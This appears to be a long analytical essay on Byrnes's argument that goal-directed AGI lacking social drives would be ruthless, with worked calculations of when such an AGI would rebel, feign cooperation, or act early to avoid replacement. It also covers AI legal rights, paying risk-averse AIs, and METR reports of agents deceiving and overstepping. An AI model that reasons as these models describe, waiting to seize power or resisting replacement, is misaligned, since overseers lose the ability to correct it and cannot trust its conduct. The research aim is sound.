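Byrnes argues that an AI could not found a company and run it for years, or invent a new branch of science, by choosing actions at random. Something in its design must find the rare actions that work, and Byrnes thinks only two mechanisms can do this in practice. One is imitation, in which the AI learns to do what a skilled person would do. The other is consequentialism, which here means having goals for the future and searching for actions that achieve them.

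A brain-like AGI would use the second mechanism. It would plan by predicting the results of each possible action and choosing the one that looked most rewarding. Programmers build such algorithms to find whatever scores best on an objective, so the harm an action does counts against it only if the objective penalizes that harm.

This is how a harmless-sounding objective can go wrong. If programmers reward the system when a human is happy, a thorough search may arrive at drugging the human by force. If they penalise lying, they can penalise only the lies they notice. An undetected lie brings no more penalty than the truth, so the search will select the lie whenever it is more useful. The penalty therefore discourages getting caught rather than lying itself. In the till example, the programmers have supplied the loss *L*, which follows detection, but not the guilt *c*, which a thief feels even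 if undetected.

People also plan and learn from reward, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to our evolved social instincts. He hopes programmers will give AI something similar, but thinks nobody yet knows how.

Some of these steps are better supported than others. Researchers have often seen reward-driven systems exploit badly written objectives, and Byrnes cites a 2020 DeepMind article on the problem. But exploiting a loophole is much simpler than behaving well for years while waiting for a chance to take over. Byrnes accepts that today's AI provides no direct evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. His claim that only two mechanisms work is an assertion, and a system could combine them.

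The danger Byrnes describes comes from combining powerful search with an objective that leaves out something people care about. His argument does not imply that intelligence itself makes a system callous, and he has no objection to ruthless search in an AI that plays chess or designs chips.

### The power threshold

Suppose an AGI without prosocial drives values continued cooperation with its overseers at 100 and a successful takeover at 1,000. If it tries to take over and fails, they shut it down, which it values at 0. Let *s* be its chance of success. Rebelling is better than cooperating when

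1,000*s* > 100,

so the threshold is a 10% chance of success. At 5%, rebelling is worth only 50 and the AGI cooperates. At 20%, rebelling is worth 200 and it rebels. Its goals are the same in both cases, and only its power has changed.

The calculation is the same as for the employee at the till, but the temptation is much larger. A successful takeover gains 900 compared with cooperating, and a failed one loses 100, so the break-even chance of failure is 900/1,000, or 0.9. A one-in-five chance of detection was enough to keep the employee honest, but the overseers of this AGI need to be able to defeat nine takeover attempts in ten, and the AGI has to believe that they can.

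Some concern for people would raise the threshold for rebelling but might not rule rebellion out. If harming people felt as bad to the AGI as losing 150, it would rebel only when its chance of success was above 25%. To stop an AGI that was certain to win, harming people would have to feel as bad as a loss of at least 900. A drive for human approval might also weaken once the AGI no longer needed anyone.

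### Why it might wait, or act early

At a 12% chance of success, rebelling is worth 120 and cooperating 100, so an AGI that had to choose once and for all would rebel. But it may be able to wait. If it expects its chance of success to reach 30% next year, cooperating until then and rebelling afterwards is worth about 300. It should wait unless it values an outcome next year at less than 40% of the same outcome today. Its overseers would meanwhile see a year of good conduct from an AGI for which rebelling was already worth more than permanent cooperation.

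An AGI can do better by waiting even if its chances of a successful rebellion are not rising on average. Suppose those chances are equally likely to be 22% or 2% next year. At 22% it rebels, which is worth 220, and at 2% it goes on cooperating, which is worth 100. Waiting is therefore worth 160 on average, compared with 120 for rebelling now.

An AGI that is waiting until it is stronger also has reason to be careful in small matters. If a lie would gain it 5 but getting caught would lose it a future worth 300, even a 2% chance of detection is enough to make the lie not worth telling. Minor honesty is therefore weak evidence of good motives in a patient AGI, because the more it hopes to gain later, the more reason it has to behave well now.

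The prospect of replacement, by contrast, gives the AGI a reason to rebel sooner. Suppose its overseers may replace it with a version that has different goals, an outcome it values at 0. If the chance of this within the year is 70%, the AGI has only a 30% chance of still being there to rebel later. Waiting is then worth only 90, and the AGI should rebel at once. The two options are equally good when the chance of replacement is 60%.

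An AGI that expects to be replaced might rebel even if it is much weaker than its overseers. Suppose its chance of success will stay at 5%, and there is an 80% chance that its overseers will replace it before it gets anything from cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 20 and rebellion 50. The chance of success above which rebellion is worth more than cooperation has fallen from 10% to 2%, much as a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in a repeated game. The overseers may still be right to replace the AGI, because leaving it in place could give its chance of success time to reach 30%. But they cannot assume that a safe AGI will stay safe once it expects to be replaced.

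### How far the comparison with psychopathy holds

The people in Basel who complied because of sanctions offer some evidence that a threat can produce good conduct without concern for others. Osumi's callous students did not seem to need anxiety to respond to a threat, so an AGI might not need anything like fear either.

In other respects, comparing an AGI to people with psychopathic traits could make it look easier to catch than it would be. Many offenders with these traits give themselves away through impulsive, badly planned crimes. A patient AGI might not give itself away like this, much like the cold manipulator whom the PCL-R misses.

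For the same reason, it is not very reassuring that high scorers in prison did not seem to depend on supervision much more than other prisoners. Including impulsive men in that group may hide how much the colder men depend on supervision. An AGI without that impulsivity could fit the simple prudential account better than prisoners do.

An AGI might not be patient, though. Programmers influence how much weight a system gives to later rewards, and an AGI that gave little weight to next year's would rebel with a 12% chance of success instead of waiting. The attempt would probably fail and reveal its motives. However, a developer who wants an AGI to run a company for years has a commercial reason to make it patient.

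The comparison also fails at high levels of power, because no human becomes powerful enough to escape all sanctions. The heir in Hobbes's example who kills the king still has to sleep, needs guards he can trust, and will grow old. An AGI that could run its own power stations and repair its own computers might depend on nobody. The studies of students, employees and prisoners include no one in that position, so they cannot show what someone without a conscience would do in it.

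An AGI may also have no human-like selfish wants. People with psychopathic traits often want money, admiration or excitement, which gives others something to take away. Prison or disgrace would deter such an AGI only if it interfered with the AGI's goals.

This could make the AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on its goal. If it wanted only to finish today's accounts, it would gain very little from a takeover. If a takeover were worth 110 to it instead of 1,000, it would cooperate until its chance of success passed 91%. But if its goal had no natural limit, such as making as much scientific progress as possible, it could always benefit from having more computers and fewer people able to switch it off. It could then have reason to take over even if it didn't want power for its own sake. A developer therefore needs to know what the AGI is trying to achieve as well as whether it cares about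 people.

### Could an AGI learn decency by imitation?

Large language models first learn by predicting text that people have written. Byrnes agrees that this imitation does not make a system ruthless by default, since most of the people it imitates are not ruthless. But he doubts that imitation can take AI far beyond what people already know. If he is right, either language models will never become superintelligent and a different design based on goal-directed search eventually will, or developers will make language models superintelligent by adding the full power of that search, which will also make them ruthless.

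Byrnes supports this by pointing out that our ancestors invented language, science and industry without anyone to copy. In the discussion under his post, he imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make similar progress, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have to choose ideas that served some goal, because otherwise errors would pile up. Over the centuries, what they learned this way would far outweigh what they had learned from people.

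A commenter objected that a goal-directed system built on imitation could keep human-like goals. People pursue goals and invent things, and they also have social instincts, so a good enough imitation of them might include both. The commenter also pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language models' training, which makes Byrnes's belief that their abilities come mostly from imitation less certain.

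His first possibility looks less likely than it did in February. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. If language models become superintelligent, the dispute will be about the second possibility, and it will matter whether the decency they learned from people survives further training. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter has shown whether it would.

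This objection offers little reassurance about brain-like AGI itself. Byrnes argues that brains do not learn by imitation the way language models do, because predicting what someone will say is a different process from moving one's own mouth. A brain-like AGI would therefore not get its decency from predicting human text. The success of language models is a reason to think that developers may never build such an AGI, but it is not a reason to think that one would be safe.

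### Would other AIs keep it in check?

An AGI might still hold back for fear of other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving advanced AIs legal personhood, and argues that they would stay loyal to the arrangement partly because it protected them from one another. If rivals helped defend humans, the AGI's chance of success in the calculation above could fall from 20% to 8%, and it would go back to cooperating.

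Rival AGIs could also ally against humans. Suppose two AGIs each have an 8% chance of success alone and a 30% chance together. If they would split the 1,000 equally, a joint attempt is worth 150 to each, more than the 100 from cooperating with humans. They would also need to trust each other to share the winnings, which might be difficult for two agents without prosocial drives. But they could cooperate long enough to defeat humans and fall out afterwards.

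In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that copies of an AGI are best treated as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. A thousand such copies would therefore not provide a thousand independent checks. Salib and Goldstein think it plausible that the first AGI will be the only meaningful actor of its kind, even though it could be copied millions of times. Other AIs would be a useful check only if they had different goals and a reason to side with humans. An agreement that protects AIs from one another gives them that reason only if it also covers humans.

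### Trade and legal rights

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein make the most developed case for peaceful cooperation with an AI that does not share our goals. Their argument covers only the wide range of AIs between those that humans can reliably control and those that can reliably overpower humanity. Within that range, either side might win a conflict, and both would suffer from it.

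In the model, humans and the AI can each attack or ignore the other. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down and retraining it. An attack by the AI is anything it does that could stop humans from pursuing their goals.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans ignore the AI | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The AI gets more by attacking whether humans attack (1,000 instead of nothing) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000), and the same is true for humans.

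Salib and Goldstein expect humans to attack because current law treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, and the law lets the company switch. An AI that expects its owner to shut it down for this reason gains little by cooperating, and threatening it with further punishment will not help much either.

The model is deliberately simple, treating humanity as one player and giving an attacker the full 5,000 whenever the other side does not attack. That figure would be far too high for an AI with a 5% chance of success, and peace would be its better choice, so the model does not apply to weak AIs.

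Salib and Goldstein argue that promising not to shut the AI down would not solve the problem. Humans might break the promise once they had a better AI, and an agreement not to destroy each other is impossible to enforce, because the destroyed side could not sue. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. An AI could then, for example, trade a cancer treatment for computing power to use for its own purposes. Each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce. Over time, the prospect of further trade could be worth more to both sides than winning a war. The AI would also have property to lose, so fines could deter it.

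Trade makes cooperation more valuable, which raises the power threshold, the chance of success above which an AGI would rebel. If the value of cooperation rises from 100 to 400, the threshold rises from 10% to 40%, and an AGI with a 20% chance of success no longer rebels. Paying an AI for its work would have the same effect. But an AGI that grows rich through trade may also become more powerful, and if its chance of success rises to 45%, it again has reason to rebel. Salib and Goldstein think the incentives for peace will usually be stronger, but that depends on the value of trade rising faster than the AGI's chance of winning.

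They also argue that humans could have something to offer long after AIs became better at every task. Suppose that in an hour an AGI can do 100 units of research or 20 of office work, while a person can do 1 unit of research or 10 of office work. The AGI would have to give up 50 units of research to do the person's 10 units of office work, so it gains by paying the person anything worth less than that. Economists call this comparative advantage.

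Comparative advantage means both sides can gain from trade, but an AGI might still gain more from conquest. The land and electricity that keep a person alive might be worth more to it than the person's office work. Salib and Goldstein accept that a sufficiently powerful AI may need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. If the AGI in the earlier example were certain to win, it would cooperate only if cooperation were worth at least 1,000 to it, as much as taking over. So legal rights might keep an AGI cooperative for longer, but it might still stop cooperating once it became powerful enough.

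Some experts worry that legal rights would prevent humans from switching off a dangerous AI. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law already balances competing rights and sets fair procedures for restricting them, so it could recognise an AI's rights and still allow an off-switch. Fair procedures might also give a purely prudent AGI a reason to behave well, because it could avoid shutdown if it knew which conduct would lead to it. An AGI that expected shutdown whatever it did would have little reason to behave well. This works only if the AGI believes that humans will follow the procedures and is still weak enough for them to use the switch.

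### What current models show

Today's leading models are language models with further training, not brain-like AGI of the kind Byrnes describes, so their conduct is only indirect evidence about such an AGI. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in June that AI agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

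The first finding fits Byrnes's account of search, since appearing to finish a task can bring the same reward as finishing it. The second is good news about present risks but provides little evidence about motives, because a system with almost no chance of taking over would have no reason to try, even if it cared about nobody. Models can also behave differently when a situation looks to them like a test.

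*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an October review by METR, assessed a claim by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment in July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right. Here too, the main reason was the models' limited capabilities, and METR put less weight on the company's safeguards and on its training of the models to behave well. METR relied entirely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

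An AGI's weakness may not be reassuring for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. By November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models get larger.

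A developer who relies on an AI's weakness therefore needs a wide margin for error. Suppose the threshold is 10% and the developer puts the AI's chance of a successful takeover at 4%, but the true figure could be three times as high. The AI's chance may then already be 12%. If the AI is purely prudent and expects to become stronger, it will keep cooperating for now, and the developer will not be able to tell from its conduct that the estimate was wrong.

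## Keeping an AGI cooperative as its power grows

An AGI that cooperates only out of prudence will rebel once it is powerful enough, but how much power it needs depends on what it would lose by rebelling. Developers could try to keep cooperation in its interest until it is much more powerful. They could also try to give it motives, such as sympathy or pride, that would still restrain it when nobody could punish it.

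### What it would cost to outbid a takeover

Suppose an AI wants resources for some goal of its own. It has a 50% chance of taking over, and would end up with nothing if it tried and failed. If it is risk-neutral, meaning that it values every unit of resources equally, the attempt is worth as much to it as a guaranteed half of all resources. Humans would have to offer it more than half to make cooperation the better option.

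*Risk-Averse AIs* (Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) describes a problem with paying an AI to cooperate. Even if humans were willing to give it half of everything, the AI might not believe them, and if it did receive half, it could soon be in a position to seize the rest.

One proposal is to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each extra unit is worth less to them than the last. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over a 50% chance of $100. This could keep an AI cooperative even if it had a goal its developers never intended, as long as it preferred a safe, modest gain to a gamble on a huge one.

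The version they recommend has a simple formula. With a moderate degree of risk aversion, the utility of *x* units is

u(*x*) = 1 − e^(−0.02*x*).

Ten units are worth 0.18 and a hundred are worth 0.86, but no amount is worth more than 1. Let a failed takeover be worth 0, and let the prize for success be so large that its utility is almost exactly 1. An attempt with a chance *p* of success is then worth *p*. A certain payment of *x* is at least as good when 1 − e^(−0.02*x*) ≥ *p*, which gives

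*x* ≥ −ln(1 − *p*)/0.02.

The table shows what humans would have to pay. In the last column, the AI thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans will break their promise.

| Chance of successful takeover | Risk-neutral AI, certain payment | Risk-averse AI, certain payment | Risk-averse AI, 99.9% chance of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | half of everything | 35 | 35 |
| 0.99 | 99% of everything | 230 | 235 |
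| 0.9999 | 99.99% of everything | 460 | no payment is enough |

The last column follows from a general condition. If the AI thinks it will receive the payment with probability *q*, cooperation is worth *q*(1 − e^(−0.02*x*)), which is always less than *q*. So however much humans offer, the AI will cooperate only if *q* is greater than *p*, though a small margin can be enough. Thornley and MacAskill use a coefficient of 0.01 per dollar instead of 0.02, and imagine an AI with a 50% chance of taking over and a 51% chance of getting its money. It would cooperate for $394, or about 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10% a year. They recommend paying many times more than that, in case developers have misjudged the AI.

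An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it could steal 10 units with a 99% chance of getting away with it, or behave well for a 51% chance of a large payment. With the formula above, the theft is worth 0.18 and good behaviour 0.51. If the coefficient were 0.1, the theft would be worth 0.63, and the AI would steal small amounts but have no interest in taking over the world. At the other extreme, an AI with a coefficient of 0.000001 per dollar would want about $3.94 million in Thornley and MacAskill's example. That is roughly $1,000 a day, which they think a very capable AI could easily earn for its developer. Developers would therefore not have to set the coefficient exactly.

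### Making the offer believable

Since no payment works unless *q* is greater than *p*, the AI's trust in its developer matters more than the size of the offer. The AI has some reason to doubt an offer, because developers control almost everything it sees, and they and their users often make offers they do not mean. If the payment is due years later, the AI also has to consider whether society will have changed so much that nobody honours old promises.

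Thornley and MacAskill think the most important step is to actually pay AIs, in training as well as in use. The sums are small, so a company could build a long record of paying them. It could also keep one channel free of false offers, publish its commitments in records that would be hard to fake, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to meet AIs' reasonable requests. The legal rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would go furthest.

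Developers need to be careful about what they fake in tests. Fake opportunities to escape support the deal because they make the AI doubt real opportunities, which lowers *p*. But fake offers of payment undermine the deal because they make the AI doubt real offers, which lowers *q*.

A trusted developer would also be hard to outbid. If the AI thought the developer was 51% likely to pay and a criminal was 50% likely to, it would choose the developer's offer of $394 over the criminal's offer of the whole universe.

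### Training an AI to dislike gambles

Risk aversion is easier to reward correctly than many other traits. A developer may not be able to tell whether an AI has followed instructions across millions of lines of code, but can use the formula to work out which of two gambles the AI should choose. Companies could describe the trait in the documents they use to shape a model's character, or train the model on hypothetical choices. Thornley and MacAskill also suggest offering the model real gambles and letting it spend its winnings as it likes, subject to safety checks.

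Caution learned on small gambles may not carry over to a chance of world domination. A company could train an AI on prizes below $1,000 and test it on prizes up to $100,000, but it can't safely offer a real chance to take over. An AI that already had ambitious goals might also fake caution until its training ended. The two philosophers hope that caution, being a simple trait, would take hold before an AI understood enough to fake it.

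Early experiments are mildly encouraging. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four fairly small language models from the Gemma and Qwen families to answer as if they had been given that description. The models became more risk-averse, including in hypothetical choices with enormous stakes. The Gemma models adopted the character much more readily than the Qwen models. But when the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best Qwen versions chose the intended option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for Qwen models trained directly on the original format. The larger Gemma model became too cautious and turned down gambles it should have accepted.

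Training also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. If that held for a more powerful AI, it would value future wages less, and those wages are supposed to keep it cooperating.

Developers can't rely on models' existing caution. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk at the lowest stakes, and roughly 15% at $10 million. An AI with the utility function above would give up nearly all of the average value. If the units were dollars, it would accept $35 in place of a 50% chance of $20 million. Because the two models' caution changed with the stakes, a test at one scale may not reveal how an AI behaves at another.

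### When the AI is almost sure to win

Thornley and MacAskill accept that their proposal fails for an AI that is almost certain to succeed, because humans can't make payment even more certain than its success. They hope that, before such an AI exists, humans can pay weaker AIs to reveal goals that their developers had not intended and to help with the research needed to make later AIs safe.

Steven Byrnes doubts that caution makes a ruthless AGI safe. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says that an AGI that dislikes the risk of getting caught will "just wait until it has a really good plan". The calculation supports his view that such an AGI would eventually act, but payment changes how good the plan has to be. With a guaranteed payment of 230, the AGI should wait until its chance of success passes 99%.

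It is disputed whether the delay helps. One critic of the proposal argued online that humans might prefer an AI to rebel while it was weak, because a failed takeover would alarm people far more than a deal made in a laboratory. Thornley replied that humans would then have to give the AI a real chance of succeeding. He thinks a risk-averse AI could provide convincing evidence of its misalignment more safely. Anyone with access to it could give it some money, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and watch it buy something else.

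### An AI that can earn its own living

Byrnes's other main objection concerns AIs that act freely in the world. He imagines one with 100 copies running on 100 servers, paid for from 100 untraceable bank accounts with separate sources of income. He argues that this AI would have no particular reason to care if a human offered it $500, because it would have plenty of other ways to get the money.

A commenter replied that wealth makes no difference to an AI with this kind of utility function, which is mathematically correct. If the AI has *w* units in savings whichever option it chooses, every difference in utility between its options shrinks by the same factor, e^(−0.02*w*), so their order stays the same. But with 1,000 units in savings, gaining the whole universe would add only about two billionths to the AI's utility, and a large payment would add about as much. Real AIs can only approximate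 the formula, so with differences this small, anything else they cared about even slightly would probably decide what they did.

Byrnes also pointed out that an AI that acts without human checks may be able to take what it wants at no risk, in which case *p* is close to 1 and the deal fails. The commenter suggested giving such an AI control of the account that pays it, so that payment would be at least as certain as a successful rebellion. This might keep the AI content, but humans would have secured its cooperation by giving up the power to withhold payment. Byrnes had already objected to the commenter's earlier suggestion that humans defer to the AI, on the grounds that this would release an AI with the wrong goals into the world. Giving the AI control of the account seems open to the same objection.

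### Paying for honest advice

The two sides made more progress on a narrower problem. Suppose humans ask a risk-averse AI how to protect the world from a more dangerous AI, and can't tell good advice from bad until it is too late. Byrnes argued that the risk-averse AI would do best by telling them what they wanted to hear, collecting its fee and enjoying it until disaster struck. Giving honest advice could be even worse for the AI than rebelling if the advice was unlikely to persuade them.

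Thornley answered that this depends on how humans pay. They could pay the AI a fee for doing as they ask without any sign of misconduct, whether or not they adopt its plan, and a bonus if they survive and later judge its advice good. The table compares the two schemes, using the earlier utility function, a fee of 100 and a bonus of 100. It assumes that rebellion has a 50% chance of success and honest advice a 30% chance, and that humans always accept flattering advice.

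| What the AI does | Fee only if humans accept the advice | Fee in any case, and a later bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Rebels | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Gives flattering advice | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Gives honest advice | 0.26 | 0.90 |

Under Thornley's scheme, honesty ranks first, but only slightly ahead of flattery. A bigger bonus would barely widen the gap, because the fee already gives the AI most of the utility it can get. Cutting the fee to 50 and offering a very large bonus would make honest advice worth 0.74 and flattery 0.63, but it would make cooperation as a whole less attractive compared with rebellion. The AI would also have to trust humans to pay a bonus that might not be due for years.

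### Sympathy and approval as rewards

Payment doesn't change the AGI's reasons for cooperating. Byrnes would prefer to change those reasons, starting from Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward, which make it pleasant to think about other people's happiness and approval.

Byrnes thinks a powerful AGI with sympathy alone would be dangerous, because it might drug everyone to increase their pleasure. In humans, the wish for approval counters this tendency by encouraging respect for social norms and other people's preferences. Both drives also have hostile versions, which make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to provoke a fight, and Byrnes would leave these out of an AGI.

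Copying the two friendly drives would still leave several problems. The AGI would have to apply them to the right things. Otherwise it might feel no more for people than people feel for bacteria, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It also must not become too fond of approval. An AGI that wanted people to approve of it now would flatter them, and one that wanted their long-term approval might brainwash them.

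Byrnes therefore puts most of his hope in pride. People who enjoy the approval of someone they admire can also enjoy imagining it, and over time they may come to value being a certain kind of person even when alone. Someone might become proud of being honest because their friends admire honesty. Someone else might dislike confusion and love working things out, and so grow proud of seeing clearly and telling others what they see. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI, because an AGI that learned from people's approval might find it easier to seem honest than to be honest.

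### Does honesty depend on a slight chance of getting caught?

Pride would do little to keep an AGI cooperative if it faded once the AGI had nothing to fear from anyone. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes debates whether this would happen, arguing as both a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from the theory that people mostly act to gain prestige, and uses Byrnes's own honesty as an example. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist argues that this deters him only because getting caught is conceivable. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, so nothing would stop it from lying. On this view, the wish for approval produces cooperation only among people of roughly equal power, who can catch and shame one another. The pessimist adds that people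 often go astray when they are cut off from others or have unchecked power over them.

The optimist replies that people also care about judges who can't catch them. Someone may want to live up to the standards of Jesus, or even of a cartoon character, who can't be brainwashed into approving. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for 30 years and in his view stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist then reconsiders the fear of getting caught. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person would not much mind it, yet he is hardly bothered by annoying people with a public disagreement if he is confident that he is right. So he fears falling short of his own idea of himself as honest and correct, in private as well as in public.

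The pessimist's deeper objection is that if an AGI's sense of right and wrong keeps adjusting to human feedback, new technology will eventually lead to situations where the feedback no longer matches what people meant. If it stops adjusting, its old lessons may lose their meaning as the world changes. Byrnes does not resolve this. He tentatively concludes that some motives, such as pride in one's own virtues, can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI's drives are set up correctly. His favourite plan is to build an AGI that loves finding the truth and will tell people things they do not want to hear. He expects even that to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

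One man's account of his own honesty is weak evidence, and the example of a single politician is only slightly stronger. Experiments on ordinary people give each side some support. Heck and colleagues estimated that about three-quarters of people would not lie about a private die roll, which suggests that many are honest without much fear of detection. But in Basel, only 14% of students shared generously when their partners could not punish them. Neither experiment gave anyone lasting power over other people, so neither can show whether people would stay honest with as much power as the pessimist worries about.

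Pride and payment might work better together than either does alone. In the earlier example, a risk-neutral AGI that was certain to win would hold back only if harming people felt as bad as losing 900. For a risk-averse AGI, the whole prize is worth less than 1, and a certain payment of 230 is already worth 0.99. A reluctance to betray people that was worth just over 0.01 would then be enough, even if success was certain. A slight dislike of people would be equally decisive in the other direction. Both the risk aversion and the pride would also have to survive at a level of power that no developer could safely test.

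### Giving AI something of its own to protect

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has another idea for supplying the missing motive. Crable reports in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that Damasio thinks an AI should plan and behave as if harm to others were happening to itself. In a 2019 paper, Damasio and a former doctoral student proposed programming an AI to treat certain internal variables as its "integrity" or "health" and to keep them in balance. Bad actions would upset the balance and good ones would restore it. Damasio has a US patent on the idea.

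Crable argues that even human sociopaths fear what might happen to them, while today's AI does not. But being vulnerable does not make people with strong psychopathic traits care about anyone else. An AI with a "health" of its own to protect would also have a new reason to resist its overseers, who could damage it or switch it off. Crable notes that an AI threatened with shutdown may simply learn to avoid detection.

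The variables act as a sanction if they change only when overseers notice misconduct, but work like guilt if they change whenever the AI believes that it has hurt someone. In the second case, programmers would face much the same task as with Sympathy Reward. They would have to find the AI's beliefs about other people's suffering inside its software, connect them to the right variables, and stop the AI from adjusting those variables directly. Crable suggests that such an AI may be some way off.

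Asking a chatbot to be kind does not seem to be a substitute for empathy. Roshni Lulla, a psychology doctoral student, told Crable that chatbots readily adopted dark triad personalities when she prompted them to. When she asked for strongly prosocial behaviour, they became only neutral.
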